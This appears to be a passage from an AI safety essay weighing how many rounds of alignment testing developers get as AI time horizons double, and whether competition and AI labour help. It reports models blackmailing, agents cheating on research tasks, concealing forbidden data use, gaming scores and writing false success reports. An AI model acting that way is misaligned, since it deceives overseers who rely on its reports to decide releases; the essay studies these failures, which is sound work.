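That takes 35 months at the older rate of one doubling every seven months, and 18 months at the recent rate of one every 3.6 months. If AI-run research shortens each successive doubling, it would take less time. The 1,000-hour mark is only an example, because nobody knows at what horizon, if any, a misaligned model would become catastrophic.

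How much developers can do in those months depends on how long they need to find a failure, understand it and train a fix into a new model. Anthropic found its models' tendency to blackmail around the release of Claude 4 in May 2025, and Kutasov and colleagues report substantially better alignment from Claude Opus 4.5, released that November. The table is therefore based on an assumed six months for each round of testing and repair.

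| How fast time horizons double | Time from 30 to 1,000 hours | Complete rounds of repair | Growth in horizon during the first round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every 7 months | 35 months | 5 | 1.8-fold |
| Every 3.6 months | 18 months | 3 | 3.2-fold |
| 3.6 months at first, then 20% less each time | 12 months | 2 | 3.6-fold |
| 3.6 months at first, then 30% less each time | 10 months | 1 | 3.9-fold |

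Every row describes continuous progress. In the first, researchers get five rounds to learn from their mistakes, and each remedy has to work on a model with less than twice the horizon of the one they studied. In the last, they get one round, and the model they were worried about would already exist by the time they finished a second. The doubling time therefore matters at least as much for alignment testing as whether there is a jump. A one-year jump at the slower rate would still leave 23 months, which is more than smooth progress leaves at the recent rate.

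#### Whether competitors can use the time

Developers don't necessarily use the available time to work on safety. Anthropic trained one version of Mythos 5 with the early alignment tasks and one without them. Weak evidence suggested that the tasks made the model lazy, and employees found the version without them much more usable. That version's alignment scores were slightly worse, but within the usual variation between training runs. Anthropic released it because it expected users to prefer it too, and has since called leaving out the tasks a mistake. Anthropic doesn't blame competition, but a company with rivals has an obvious reason to choose the model its customers will like.

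That spring, according to Anthropic, the company was already producing training environments faster than its systems could vet them. Some environments rewarded models for cheating, and human reviewers dismissed some of the automated warnings as false alarms. In April it stopped all changes to these environments for about a month, and found problems in more than 10% of those it was using. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work.

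So competition doesn't stop a leading company from slowing parts of its work, but the company now loses more ground when it does. If it stands still for a month to do safety work while its rival advances, the rival's horizon grows by about 10% at a seven-month doubling time and by about 21%, or twice as much, at 3.6 months.

Companies could slow down without falling behind their competitors if they all did so together. Anthropic says the world would benefit from having a verifiable way to do that as soon as possible. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) suggests that safety research could help decide whether the whole field should slow down as it approaches AI that can improve itself. Mowshowitz's condition for iterative deployment, that developers use it to learn when to stop, is much easier to meet if stopping doesn't give someone else the lead.

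#### Whether AI labour can replace the missing months

AI can also do some of the safety research. Researchers would have to work 1.9 times as fast to fit 35 months of work into 18, and 3.5 times as fast to fit it into ten. If research output grows with the square root of labour when computing power is fixed, as Cotra assumes, the first speedup requires about four times as much labour and the second about 12 times. Companies could use less labour if they also gave safety research more computing power.

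For problems with a clear score, that much labour is already cheap. An agent in the study by Chen and colleagues cost about $4 an hour to run, not counting the chips that trained the models, while the human researchers earned $150 an hour. A team of five agents working for the full 48 hours therefore cost less than $1,000. The agents' best methods beat the ideas of 28 experienced researchers, although the researchers had at most eight hours each and couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results. Claude also helped Anthropic investigate its incidents by reviewing 9.2 million transcripts that the first stage of the search had flagged, far more than any human team could have read.

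Agents are less dependable when it is hard to tell whether they have succeeded. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs, including attempts to conceal the use of forbidden data. The agents in the weak-to-strong experiments found that the most common answer to a maths problem was often right, which let them score well without doing the task the researchers had set. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes AI agents whose write-ups convinced reviewers of successes they hadn't achieved, occasionally even when the reviewer had instructions to look for that kind of cheating. In safety research, a false report of success can do more harm than no result, because a developer may rely on it when deciding whether to release a model.

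AI speeds up capability research as well as safety research. If it doubles the pace of both, researchers can do as much safety work as before between one level of capability and the next, but they have half as long for work that AI can't speed up, such as watching how a model behaves over months of use or agreeing on rules with other companies. For safety research to gain on capability research, AI would have to speed it up more. The opposite seems more likely for the hardest safety problems, because a program can often check whether a model has become more capable, but nobody has a reliable test of whether it would stay aligned if it became powerful.

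OpenAI believes developers can use more intelligent AI to align superintelligence, though it says this is "not yet proven". MIRI objects that the plan is circular, since people would have to trust an AI to solve the problem that makes it untrustworthy. An AI capable of solving alignment may also be capable of causing a catastrophe, and nobody knows which ability comes first or how far apart they are. The objection is weaker for the well-defined work that agents already do, because people can check the results and the models doing it are not yet powerful enough to cause a catastrophe. If such work could solve most of the alignment problem, 18 months might be enough, but extra labour won't make up for the lost time if the essential part needs an AI whose work people can't check.
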